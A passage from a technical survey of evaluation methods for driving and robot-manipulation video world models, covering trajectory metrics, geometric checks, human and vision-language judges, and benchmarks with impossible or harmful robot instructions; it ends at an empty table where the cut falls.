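Another option is to discard appearance before comparing videos. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on 400 starting scenes, half of them from internet footage with plenty of snow, fog and night driving. For each generated video, software matches points between frames, estimates depth and then estimates the camera's path. An encoder from Motion Transformer, a program that forecasts road users' paths, turns the camera's path into features. The Fréchet trajectory distance (FTD) uses the Fréchet formula to compare the features of the real and generated sets.

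On the internet scenes, FTD and FVD ranked some models in nearly opposite ways. CogVideoX, a general-purpose generator, had the third-best FVD (621) but the second-worst FTD (237). HunyuanVideo, also a general-purpose generator, had the second-worst FVD (958) but the second-best FTD (31). Each half of the benchmark has only 200 scenes, so small gaps mean little, but these are large.

FTD measures only the ego vehicle's path. If a pedestrian disappears from the predicted video and the ego vehicle would have driven straight on anyway, FTD stays the same. FTD also uses the same formula as FVD, so it shares FVD's weakness with rare events. If one real drive in a hundred includes an emergency stop and the model never generates one, FTD may hardly change.

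*Orbis* (2025), the paper on Orbis 2's predecessor, describes a comparison that handles this better. It also uses paths recovered from the videos, but measures distances between individual paths to calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated paths that lie close to some real path, and recall is the share of real paths that lie close to some generated one. "Close" means within the distance from a path to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set, so the test is stricter where paths are crowded together. Losing the emergency stops would still lower recall by only about one percentage point, but the auditor could list the unmatched real paths and see that they were all emergency stops.

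Zhou and colleagues also score each path by itself. One score combines comfort (no violent braking or swerving), how far the vehicle moves, and how sharply the path bends. Another measures whether speed and acceleration stay steady. This second score is a doubtful measure of safety, since a vehicle should slow abruptly to avoid hitting a child.

For scenes with a recorded path, average displacement error measures how far the recovered path $\hat{p}_t$ lies from the recorded one $p_t$ over $T$ steps:

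$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

A second measure, dynamic time warping, compares the shapes of the two paths and allows for differences in timing. Vista had the lowest ADE, at 19.7, and VaViM had the highest, at 41.9. Zhou and colleagues point out that a large error can mean either that the model did not follow the path or that blurred and unstable frames caused the software to recover the path incorrectly.

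VaViM's results also show why stability scores need to be paired with other measures. On the internet scenes, it ranked first of the 14 models for consistency between frames and for the share of videos without an abnormal disappearance (98%), but last on both FVD and FTD. Its path steadiness score was only 0.09. Videos in which almost nothing happens could produce this pattern, since cars rarely vanish from a scene that hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct for this by sampling slow videos more sparsely, but this doesn't seem to have been enough.

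### Recovering objects and geometry

FVD and JEDi don't show an auditor which car is wrong or where it is. A more direct approach is to run standard vision software on the generated video and check what it finds. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale, with 24 dimensions, of which 20 are computed and four are human ratings. No model came first on every dimension. OpenDWM and DiST-4D, two models that generate video for several cameras around a car, are the most instructive to compare. The last column gives what the paper calls an empirical maximum, which appears to be the score of real footage.

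| Measure | OpenDWM | DiST-4D | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject fidelity (higher is better) | 36.3 | 30.3 | 60.2 |
| Identity between frames (higher) | 83.1 | 79.4 | 83.3 |
| FVD (lower) | 90.4 | 58.1 | – |
| Depth change between frames (lower) | 18.2 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Matches between cameras (higher) | 211 | 390 | 571 |
| Re-rendering error (lower) | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Depth error after reconstruction (lower) | 0.088 | 0.080 | – |
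| 3D detection (higher) | 22.0 | 33.2 | 44.7 |
| 3D tracking (higher) | 6.9 | 15.3 | 36.3 |

Even scores on FVD, a standard measure, aren't directly comparable between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* lists an FVD of 55.7 on nuScenes for a third model, DriveDreamer-2, whereas Liang and colleagues measured 127.1. Differences in clip length, conditioning or image processing could contribute to the gap.

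Subject fidelity measures how confidently object classifiers recognise the vehicles and pedestrians in the generated video. The software cuts out each object using the box that specified where the model should draw it. The supplement to *WorldLens* gives a formula that weights vehicles and pedestrians equally, but the published totals fit a weighting of 90% for vehicles and 10% for pedestrians. With equal weights, DreamForge would rank first instead of OpenDWM, because it scores 77.1 for pedestrians against OpenDWM's 56.7.

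Identity tracking checks whether an object looks the same from one frame to the next. A network built to recognise the same car or person in different pictures turns each cropped image of the object into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between vectors from consecutive frames. The score should fall when a car changes colour or shape. It may not fall when a car vanishes, because the software first drops frames where the confidence score for the object is too low, and those may be the frames where the car is gone.

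The depth score has a similar gap. A program estimates how far away everything is in each frame, and the score measures how much those estimates change from one frame to the next. Lower is better. Sudden jumps in geometry raise the score, but a frozen video would score zero, which is better than real footage. A video in which a car always appears ten metres too far away would also score well.

Cross-view matching applies to cars with several cameras. The views from neighbouring cameras overlap at the edges, so the same kerb or van should appear in both pictures, and the software looks for matching points there. The paper's text ranks OpenDWM above DiST-4D on this measure, but its tables show DiST-4D far ahead.

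The most demanding geometric test is 4D reconstruction, which rebuilds the scene in three dimensions over time. The software fits a cloud of small coloured blobs to a clip of sixteen frames from six cameras, then renders the result from the original camera positions. If the generated views are inconsistent, no single scene fits them all, and the blobs float in mid-air. Re-rendering error measures how far the rendered pictures differ from the generated ones. Rendering the scene from a camera one metre to the side exposes further errors in geometry that looked right only from the original position.

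The software also reconstructs the real clip and compares depths at each pixel on the roads and vehicles in the real footage. For pixel $p$, the error is

$$\frac{|\hat{D}(p) - D(p)|}{D(p)}$$

where $\hat{D}$ is the depth from the generated clip and $D$ the depth from the real one. DiST-4D's 0.080 means an average error of 8%. A car that the model invented on an empty stretch of road could raise this error, but only by a little, because the average covers every road and vehicle pixel. A missing pedestrian on the pavement wouldn't count at all.

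Finally, Liang and colleagues applied detectors trained on real footage. A program called BEVFusion looks for road users in the generated frames, and the score compares its findings with the true boxes. OpenDWM, which led on subject fidelity, came last of the six models here. The combined detection score even understates the gap, since half of it measures the size, direction, speed and similar properties of the objects the detector did find. Average precision, which makes up the other half, was 0.366 on real footage, 0.224 for DiST-4D and about 0.094 for OpenDWM. (The supplement prints 0.944 for OpenDWM, but only 0.0944 reproduces its combined score.)

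OpenDWM draws more recognisable cars than DiST-4D, but the detector is much worse at locating them. Liang and colleagues suggest that training on many datasets moved OpenDWM away from the style of nuScenes, the dataset used in these tests. If so, the detector missed some cars because of their style, not their position. DiST-4D also had the advantage of being conditioned on real frames. A low detection score can therefore mean that the model left out a car, put it in the wrong place, or drew it in a way the detector didn't recognise.

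Detection scores also compare the output against the true boxes, which is fair only if the model was given those boxes. If the model predicts the traffic itself, any acceptable future that differs from the true boxes counts as an error.

### A planner driving through generated video

Liang and colleagues also tested whether driving software could operate inside these generated worlds. They used a different set of models that included neither OpenDWM nor DiST-4D, so the results can't show whether better looks or better geometry helps a planner.

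In the open-loop version, the planner watches generated video and proposes a path, but its decisions don't affect what it sees next. A score checks the path over about four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded movements:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so a smooth ride can't make up for a crash. The five models with open-loop scores got between 71% and 79%.

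In the closed-loop version, a traffic simulator updates the positions of all road users, the world model draws the new scene from that layout and its last three frames, and the planner decides what to do next. This cycle repeats twice per simulated second until the planner finishes the route, hits something or leaves the road. On average, the planner completed only 7% to 14% of the route.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic video isn't yet an adequate substitute for real data in this kind of control. They may be right, but the drop from 79% to 14% is weaker evidence than it looks. One number is a score for four seconds of driving, while the other is how far the planner gets before its first serious mistake. For MagicDrive-V2, which had the best open-loop score, the product of the collision and drivable-area scores is about 95%. If a planner had a 95% chance of getting through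 each four-second stretch, independently of the others, it would complete on average about half of a two-minute route but only 13% of a ten-minute one. A long route could therefore produce most of the drop even if feedback between planner and video added no errors.

The test also can't show whether the planner or the world model failed. A planner that left the road may have followed a misplaced lane marking in the video, but it might also have failed at the same bend with perfect images. Finding out would require running the same planner on the same routes with trustworthy images, and the paper reports no such baseline for route completion. The supplement to *WorldLens* describes only five simulated sequences on two maps, so a single difficult junction could affect all the results. Oefinger and colleagues make it a separate requirement to distinguish planner failures from world model failures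 before anyone relies on such a test.

### Which faults these scores can detect

The five fault classes from Baraldi and colleagues' audit differ a lot in how well these scores cover them.

| Fault class | Faults the scores can detect | Faults they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Vehicles and pedestrians that a classifier can't recognise | One blurred pedestrian among many clear cars |
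| Temporal consistency | Flicker, changes of identity, many disappearances | A frozen scene, or a vanished car whose frames the software dropped |
| Physical conformity | Unstable geometry, violent movements of the ego vehicle | A nearby car that stops impossibly fast but looks solid throughout |
| Traffic adherence | Very little | A car that runs a red light |
| Condition consistency | Objects missing from their boxes, an ego path far from the recorded one | A wrong response to an action that nobody recorded |

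These scores capture traffic adherence least well because it depends on relations between things, such as a signal's colour and a car's position at that moment. A detector could find both objects and give the video full marks even if the car ran a red light. Failing to catch objects that disappear is a more serious gap, which Zhou and colleagues' benchmark covers with a direct check. Their software finds the last frame that shows an object and the first frame without it, then uses a vision-language model to judge whether the object could have moved out of view or behind something. The resulting score counts affected videos, so it doesn't reflect what vanished or how close it was to the ego vehicle's path.

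For the last class, the limit comes mostly from the data. For example, FVD in *ReactDrive* compares real and generated videos only along paths that the ego vehicle drove. A planner also needs predictions for paths the vehicle didn't drive, and a model could score well on the recorded paths while showing the same clear road for every alternative.

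## Human raters and vision-language models as judges

A person watching a generated clip can see that a car has driven through a red light, but scores based on image features and geometry usually miss this kind of fault. Human rating is slow, however. The ratings that Liang and colleagues collected for *WorldLens* took a little over two minutes each and more than 930 hours in total. Many auditors therefore score clips with vision-language judges, which are models that take video and text as input. Auditors usually check such a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, so the check depends on the quality of those ratings.

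### How people rate clips

Raters normally work from a rubric, a written description of what each score means. For *WorldLens*, ten annotators in two independent groups rated clips from six driving models for realism, physical plausibility, consistency in space and time, and behavioural safety. Each group scored every clip. Beside the video, the annotators saw three computed views of the scene: a map of what each pixel shows, a depth map, and 3D boxes around the road users. They produced 26,808 records, each with a score from 1 to 10 and a short written reason.

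If the two groups' scores diverged, annotators rated the clip again. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on visual tasks such as solving mazes and sorting objects. Two annotators each ranked the same three videos, and the team discarded any pair of videos that the annotators had put in opposite orders, instead of having it rated again. Both methods give cleaner labels, but the final labels no longer show how often people disagreed. Discarding disputed pairs also makes any judge tested on the remaining pairs look more accurate, because the cases that people found hard are gone.

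For *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) collected only one rating for each of 439 generated robot clips, and all the raters were members of the research team. Without a second rating, nobody can tell how much of a judge's apparent error comes from noise in the human labels.

Their rubric has the advantage of scoring different things separately. Annotators rated physical plausibility from 1 to 4 and recorded whether the robot completed its task. For 119 clips, the prompt also stated a property that the first frame didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses, and annotators rated whether the video reflected it. They found 47 of these clips plausible, but 34 of the 47 did not reflect the stated property. A generator called MAGI had the highest average plausibility in this group, 3.1, yet completed only 7% of the tasks. Its robots often barely moved, which left little opportunity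 for physical errors. A single overall score could have hidden this difference between plausibility and task completion. However, the form had no "can't tell" option, so a low score for the stated property can mean either that the video contradicted it or that the robot never did anything to reveal it.

### Six driving models with a median of 2

The behavioural-safety ratings in *WorldLens* are near the bottom of the ten-point scale. For all six models, both the lowest score and the median are 2.

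| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDWM | 2.60 | 1.25 | 8 |
| DiST-4D | 2.59 | 1.34 | 6 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 2.53 | 1.18 | 10 |
| X-Scene | 2.32 | 0.69 | 4 |
| MagicDrive | 2.31 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DreamForge | 2.29 | 0.62 | 4 |

If all the scores are whole numbers, MagicDrive's mean and standard deviation imply that about 80% of its clips scored 2. The differences between models therefore come from the minority of clips that scored higher.

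A rough test of whether two means really differ is whether the gap is at least twice its standard error, $\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations and $n$ is the number of independent clips from each model. The gap between OpenDWM and MagicDrive would pass with about 93 clips from each. The gap between OpenDWM and DiST-4D, which is 0.007 before rounding, would need about 270,000. So a few hundred clips per model could separate the top three models from the bottom three, but couldn't rank the models within either group. (The paper's text names DiST-4D as the leader, although its table puts OpenDWM very slightly ahead.)

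A score of 2 is also hard to interpret. The rubric lowers the score for collisions and ignored signals, for cars that teleport or split in two, and for flicker that makes a lane marking unreadable. A clip could get a 2 because the traffic is reckless or because the model rendered safe driving badly.

A more serious problem is that the rubric gives calm traffic higher scores, much as the traffic adherence class in Baraldi and colleagues' audit does, so a clip that correctly predicts a crash would probably score close to 1. To judge whether a planner could safely rely on a prediction, raters would need to see what really happened or answer narrower questions, such as whether a road user vanished from the ego vehicle's lane.

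### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

The simplest automatic judge is a general vision-language model that receives frames from a clip, a rubric and a request for a score, as Qwen-72B did in that audit. Engineers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on clips that people have already scored, as with VideoScore. A fine-tuned judge learns to imitate those particular raters, including their priorities, and may do worse on kinds of video that they never rated.

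Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on the *WorldLens* ratings to make their own judge, WorldLens-Agent. Given a clip and the rubric for one dimension, it outputs a score in half-point steps with a brief reason. Training changed only small sets of weights added to the part of the model that produces text. The part that turns video into features stayed the same, so training could teach the judge to weigh those features differently but couldn't add visual detail that they lack.

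Liang and colleagues tested the judge on clips from two generators and a driving simulator that were not part of its training. The judge flagged ignored red lights, near-collisions and a camera view that lifted off the ground. The researchers describe its agreement with people as strong, but they support this with example clips, not a measured correlation.

The choice of measure matters because the training scores are bunched together. A program that returned 2 for every clip would exactly match about 80% of the behavioural-safety scores for MagicDrive, but it would get no credit on two other measures.

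The first is AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose people have sorted clips into sound and faulty. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sound clip gets a better score from the judge than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{sound}} > s_{\text{faulty}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{sound}} = s_{\text{faulty}})$$

A perfect judge gets 1, while a coin toss or a constant score gets 0.5.

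The second is Spearman's rank correlation, which suits human ratings with several levels. It replaces every score by its rank and then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\operatorname{rk}(s), \operatorname{rk}(y))}{\sigma_{\operatorname{rk}(s)}\,\sigma_{\operatorname{rk}(y)}}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $y$ is the human rating and $\operatorname{rk}$ is the rank. The result is 1 if the judge and the human raters put the clips in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

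### How well judges agree with people on single clips

Milkey and colleagues tested ten openly available vision-language models on their 439 clips. They showed each model eight frames per clip and asked how physically plausible the video was. The average AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

The judges did better on average when the question was changed so that they ignored task success and the amount of movement and looked only for specific errors: objects that pass through each other, appear or vanish, float, change shape impossibly, or move with nothing touching them. On the 320 clips whose prompts matched the first frame, the average AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.64. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.55 to 0.75, but one model didn't change and another got slightly worse. The new question also helped all three judges tested on VideoPhy-2, a collection of generated videos that aren't limited to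 robots.

The group's other remedy was to add measurements of motion. Software tracks points through the clip and records, for example, what share of them disappear away from the edge of the frame, a sign that an object has vanished. It ranks the clips by the judge's score and by the five most useful measurements, then combines the two ranks:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{judge}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{signals}}$$

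The measurements and the weight $w$ come from clips of other scenarios, so they aren't tuned to the clips under test. With the original question, adding the measurements raised the average AUC from 0.53 to 0.61 for overall plausibility and from 0.58 to 0.72 for detecting whether a clip contained any violation. But the measurements alone reached 0.70 on violations, so the judges added only 0.02.

Neither remedy made the judges good at checking whether a clip reflected a property stated in the prompt. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge of plausibility with the new question, had an AUC of only 0.57 on this task, even though the question stated both the property and the expected outcome.

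Judges can also miss faults that occur between the frames they receive. Eight frames spread over five seconds are about 0.7 seconds apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres in that time. The judge in *VGI-Bench* first examines four frames per second, in short overlapping windows, and marks moments that need a closer look. It then receives eight frames per second around those moments. The full method had an AUC of 0.80, which fell to 0.77 without the closer look and to 0.75 without the short windows.

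The choice of judge made a bigger difference. He and colleagues kept the method the same and swapped in other models at similar prices.

| Model used as judge | AUC | Pairs ordered as people ordered them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.80 | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 59% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.48 | 48% |

An audit that reports only "a vision-language judge" thus omits information that can determine whether its scores are meaningful. These AUCs aren't comparable with those in *PhysicsLENS*, because He and colleagues calculated them from pairs of videos made for the same task, after discarding the disputed pairs.

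### A separate fault list for each judge

Judges also differ in which faults they can recognise. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeFit, which builds a separate fault taxonomy for each judge. The judge first describes in its own words the physics errors it finds in 200 videos, and a language model groups these descriptions into types. The judge then scores every video on each type, and a regression compares its scores with human ratings. The language model uses the results to drop types that don't track the human ratings, merge those that overlap, redefine unstable ones and add missing ones. JudgeFit keeps a change only if the judge's scores then rank the videos better without collapsing into one general impression of quality.

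Cao and colleagues applied this to 16 judges and tested them on 100 other videos from VideoPhy-2. The judges' average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.24 with a fixed list of four areas of physics, 0.27 with each judge's own first list, and 0.32 with its revised list. All 16 judges did better with their revised lists than with the fixed one, but a correlation from 100 videos has a standard error of about 0.1, so the smaller individual gains could be due to chance. The best judge, a version of Gemini-3-Flash that reasons before answering, reached 0.48, and the worst reached 0.14.

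These results show that a fitted list works better than this particular fixed one. They are weaker evidence that each judge needs its own list, because the revised lists also drew on 200 human ratings. A stricter test would use the same ratings to revise one shared list and give it to all 16 judges.

Only 5 of the 16 lists include the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other, which matters for both collisions and grasping. Long lists didn't guarantee good judgement. Two judges each covered 18 physical concepts, but their correlations were 0.48 and 0.16. Some judges also rated errors as more severe than others did, with no clear link to how well they agreed with people. A cut-off that works for one judge may therefore flag far too many or too few clips with another.

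How a program reads a judge's answer can also matter. Cao and colleagues excluded InternVL3-8B because it reported no errors in any video. Milkey and colleagues averaged the possible digit ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking the single digit it would print. With this method, InternVL3-8B had the highest AUC of the ten judges on the original question, 0.63 on the 320 ordinary clips. The two tests used different videos and questions, but a model that almost always answers "no errors" may still give that answer a slightly lower probability when something is wrong.

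### Why averages agree better than single clips

Correlations are much higher when researchers compare whole models. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents WoW-World-Eval, a benchmark for robot videos. Fifteen experts rated more than 1,200 real and generated videos. Across nine models, the benchmark's overall score had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ratings, and a rank correlation of 0.91.

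That is a good result for choosing between models, but it says little about single clips. Suppose the human rating of a clip is $M + U$ and the judge's score is $M + V$. $M$ is the general quality of the model that made the clip, while $U$ and $V$ vary from clip to clip and have nothing to do with each other. A judge like this can't tell a good clip from a bad one by the same model. If $M$ has variance $\tau^2$, and $U$ and $V$ each have variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between averages over $n$ clips per model is

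$$r_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

With $\tau^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.10 for single clips but 0.92 for averages over 100 clips, because averaging removes most of the unrelated variation.

The simplest baseline in *PhysicsLENS* gives every clip the average rating of the generator that made it, without looking at the clip. On the 119 clips with a stated hidden property, this baseline had an AUC of 0.72 for plausibility, against 0.71 for the full system of ten judges and motion measurements. Among clips from a single generator, the baseline's AUC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same score, while the full system reached 0.67. The AUC within a generator is the one that matters for discarding bad clips or for checking a single rollout before a planner acts on it.

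The 0.93 is also uncertain because it rests on nine models, three of which are versions of the same model, WoW. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.99. The figure also doesn't measure a vision-language judge alone, because the overall score combines 22 measures, including FVD, tracked paths, answers from GPT-4o, and a physics judge whose last stage of training used 1,297 human ratings.

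### Correcting a fault rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out when an auditor counts faults. Suppose the judge either flags a clip or passes it. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of faulty clips that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of sound clips that it passes. If the true fault rate is $p$, the share of clips it flags is

$$q = Se\,p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

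If 5% of one model's clips are faulty, a judge with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.80 flags 3.5% of all clips correctly and 19% wrongly, for a total of 22.5%. If 15% of a second model's clips are faulty, the total is 27.5%. The second model has three times as many faulty clips, but it would look only about a fifth worse by the judge's flag rate. This judge is not unusually bad, since its AUC would be 0.75 (the average of its sensitivity and specificity), slightly above the 0.73 that the full *PhysicsLENS* system reached for detecting violations.

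Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the first model, this gives $(0.225 - 0.20)/0.50$, or 5%, which is the true rate. But the correction works only if the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the clips being judged. Suppose another model also has a 5% fault rate, but its smoother style causes fewer false alarms, raising the judge's specificity to 0.85. The judge would flag 17.75% of its clips, and a correction that still assumed a specificity of 0.80 would give a fault rate of −4.5%.

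The auditor needs a validation sample from each world model being compared, drawn at random from the clips that the judge scored. People should label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, preferably with two people labelling each clip independently. Using these labels to correct the judge's fault rate can only recover the rate that human labellers would have found, so the corrected rate still includes their mistakes.

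The sample also has to be large. If the judge scores $N$ clips and people label $n_f$ faulty and $n_s$ sound ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_f} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_s}}$$

When faults are rare, the number of labelled fault-free clips matters most, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. With a true fault rate of 5%, 2,000 judged clips, and 100 faulty and 100 fault-free labelled clips, the standard error of the estimated fault rate is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Labelling 1,000 fault-free clips instead of 100 reduces it to about 3 points.

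But an auditor who can label 1,100 clips hardly needs this judge, because labelling 1,100 random clips and counting the faults would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The correction becomes worthwhile with a much better judge. With sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.99 and 20,000 judged clips, labels for the same 100 faulty and 1,000 sound clips would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 percentage points.

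The weaker judge could still help people find examples of faults. When 5% of all clips are faulty, about 16% of the clips it flags are faulty, so someone who checks only flagged clips will find faults roughly three times as fast as someone who checks clips at random. However, they will miss the 30% of faulty clips that the judge passes.

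## Faults in predicted robot manipulation

A robot arm has to touch things to do its work, whereas a car should touch only the road. A predicted video of an arm therefore has to show contact correctly, including whether the fingers close on a mug or beside it, and whether the mug moves only when something pushes or lifts it. The moment of contact may last a fraction of a second and cover a few pixels, and the arm may hide it from the camera. Robots also take instructions in ordinary language, and some of those instructions are impossible or dangerous to follow.

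All 13 current models tested in *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) got their two lowest scores for contact and for support and motion. *WorldPhy* ran each model on 300 robot tasks, and a specially trained judge passed or failed each video on six kinds of physical error and on whether it followed the instruction. Typical contact faults include an object rising while the gripper holds only air, or continuing to follow the gripper across a gap after release. Support and motion covers objects that hover, fall too slowly or stop for no reason. For the top three models, 83% to 86% of videos passed these two tests, compared with about 58% and 57% for Cosmos 3. Over 91% of the top three models' videos passed each of the other tests. The two lowest scores differ by less than a percentage point for every model, so the judge probably fails mostly the same videos on both, and the scores may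 reflect a single weakness.

Twelve of the 13 models did worse with grippers than with robot hands. Seven, including the six best overall, did worst when the camera was on the robot's wrist, where the view moves with the arm.

### Impossible and dangerous instructions

Most robot benchmarks use only feasible, harmless instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTrustBench*, added ones that a robot can't or shouldn't carry out. They took starting images from DROID, a collection of 76,000 recorded robot episodes, and built 1,207 pairs of image and instruction in four scenarios:

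- Normal (533 cases): the task is straightforward. In one case the arm had to handle a pencil case, and Cosmos-14B failed to pick out the right object.
- Constraint-sensitive (345 cases): the task is possible but awkward. When the target was a partly hidden drawer, Kling found it but gave the robot an extra arm.
- Counterfactual (228 cases): the instruction conflicts with the scene or with physics. One mentions a white cup that isn't there, and both Cosmos-14B and Kling invented it.
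- Adversarial (101 cases): the instruction asks for damage or an attack. In one case Kling showed the arm grasping a racket and making an attacking motion towards a person.

Li and colleagues tested five open models and two commercial ones, Kling-v2.6 and Veo-3.1-Fast, which they ran in April and May 2026. They began every instruction with "use the robotic arm to", because some models otherwise showed a human doing the job. In a check on 20 normal cases, Wan2.2 generated human hands 75% of the time without the phrase and 10% with it.

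Three people rated each of 1,260 videos, made from 180 of the cases. They used 13 criteria, grouped into six dimensions: whether the robot and objects match the starting image, whether they stay consistent over time, whether contact is plausible, whether the task gets done, visual quality and, for adversarial cases only, safety risk identification. The table gives the human scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages exclude safety.

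| Model | Normal, average | Constraint-sensitive, average | Counterfactual, task completion | Adversarial, task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| LingBot-World | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Cosmos-14B | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Cosmos-2B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
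| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Higher numbers in the last two columns are worse, because they mean the model showed something impossible or harmful. Kling scores highest in every column. The ability that makes it best at ordinary tasks also makes it the most likely to invent a missing cup or show an attack. The samples are small, and the adversarial scores are based on only 20 instructions.

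For safety risk identification, raters gave 1 to a video that fully carried out the harmful act and 5 to one that avoided it. Kling averaged 1.3 for damage to surroundings and 2.0 for attacks on people, while Veo averaged 2.3 and 2.6. Li and colleagues also tested three safety wordings added to Kling's prompts. With the original 20 instructions, 17 videos scored 1 or 2. Each wording reduced this number to 10.

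Screening the instructions before generating any video worked better. A vision-language model rejected 98 of the 101 adversarial instructions and 198 of the 228 counterfactual ones. But Li and colleagues give no rejection rate for the 878 feasible instructions, and a filter that rejected every instruction would have scored higher on the other two sets.

To cover all 1,207 cases, the group used GPT-5.4 as a judge and checked its scores against the human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.62 for both task completion and safety, not far below the agreement between human raters (0.65 and 0.71). For contact between arm and object, it was only 0.28, compared with 0.48 between raters. The automatic scores are therefore more reliable for task completion than for the plausibility of the grasp.

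### When a model should show harm

The safety score rewards refusal by giving a video full marks if the arm does nothing noticeable or does something safe instead. Whether this is the right standard depends on how the video is used afterwards.

A video that a robot will copy is in effect a plan, and a model shouldn't produce a plan for hitting someone with a racket. The same applies to videos that engineers use as demonstrations when training a policy. Li and colleagues tested models of this kind, which receive an instruction and work out the motion themselves. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) applies a similar standard to robot policies, counting a response to a harmful instruction as safe only if the policy refuses or outputs almost no movement. Refusal is clearly right for a policy, because its output moves a real arm.

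Suppose a planner uses a world model to predict what would happen if a robot swung a racket through the space where someone is standing. The model should show the racket hitting the person. A video in which the arm stays still would be a dangerous fault, because the planner would conclude that the swing is harmless. *WorldOracle* (2026) likewise holds that when a model receives actions, its predictions should follow them, including incorrect actions and failed attempts. Policy tests also need accurate predictions of failure, but *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that current models often misrepresent how and when policies fail.

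Li and colleagues explicitly exclude models that receive actions, so their scoring suits the models they tested, but it suits some of their stated motives less well. They want generated video to be trustworthy evidence of what could happen if a robot acts, and they list policy evaluation among its uses. For that purpose, Kling's low safety score doesn't count against it, and an engineer who chose a simulator by this score could end up with one that leaves out accidents.

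The form of a refusal also matters. If the system returns an error, the planner can drop the action, but if it returns a calm video, the planner has a false prediction and no warning. A filter that screens instructions returns an error, whereas the rubric gives its top score to the calm video. Mei and colleagues call for stronger content guardrails, and note that existing safety benchmarks for video models test for things like crime, hate and abusive content. But a guardrail that blocks images of people getting hurt might also block the predictions of injury that a planner most needs.

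The counterfactual cases don't have this conflict, because a video with an invented cup is wrong whether it is used as a plan, a demonstration or a prediction.

A video model can also get a good safety score because it can't depict a harmful action convincingly. Cosmos-14B's racket video, for example, shows a poor grasp and a badly deformed racket. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses this problem in robot policies by pairing each unsafe instruction with similar safe ones. On a real arm, a policy trained only on safe tasks completed 46.0% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. After training that included refusals, the figures were 47.4% and 0.4%. The steady completion rate on safe instructions shows that the policy had learned to refuse unsafe ones and hadn't just become less capable. Li and colleagues made their adversarial instructions by rewriting existing ones, so they could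 compare the two versions in much the same way.

### Unfinished tasks, invented objects and sudden jumps

In *WFM-Eval*, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide faults by how they might spoil training data. A video may show an unfinished task, extra or missing objects, or implausible motion. Vision-language models were poor judges of whether the task was finished, and the best one matched human verdicts on 74% of clips.

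For the other two kinds of fault, an object detector marks where each object is in the generated video and in a real recording of the same task. A program then counts objects that appear from nowhere, vanish, jump or drift away from their recorded positions. With $M$ frames and $K$ tracked objects, the severity score is

$$\mathrm{HSS} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{10\,n_{\text{appear}} + 8\,n_{\text{vanish}} + 5\,n_{\text{jump}} + 3\,n_{\text{drift}}}{MK}\right)$$

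where each $n$ is a count of events and lower is better. The weights reflect the group's own view of which errors do most harm to training.

This test of dynamics is narrow because it checks only positions. A mug that floats up beside an open gripper passes if it follows the recorded path. The test also counts a mug as drifting if the robot carries it sensibly by another route.

Khose and colleagues compared five models on GR1, recordings of a humanoid robot, and AgiBot, recordings of a two-armed robot in kitchens.

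| Model | GR1 (rank) | AgiBot (rank) |
|---|---|---|
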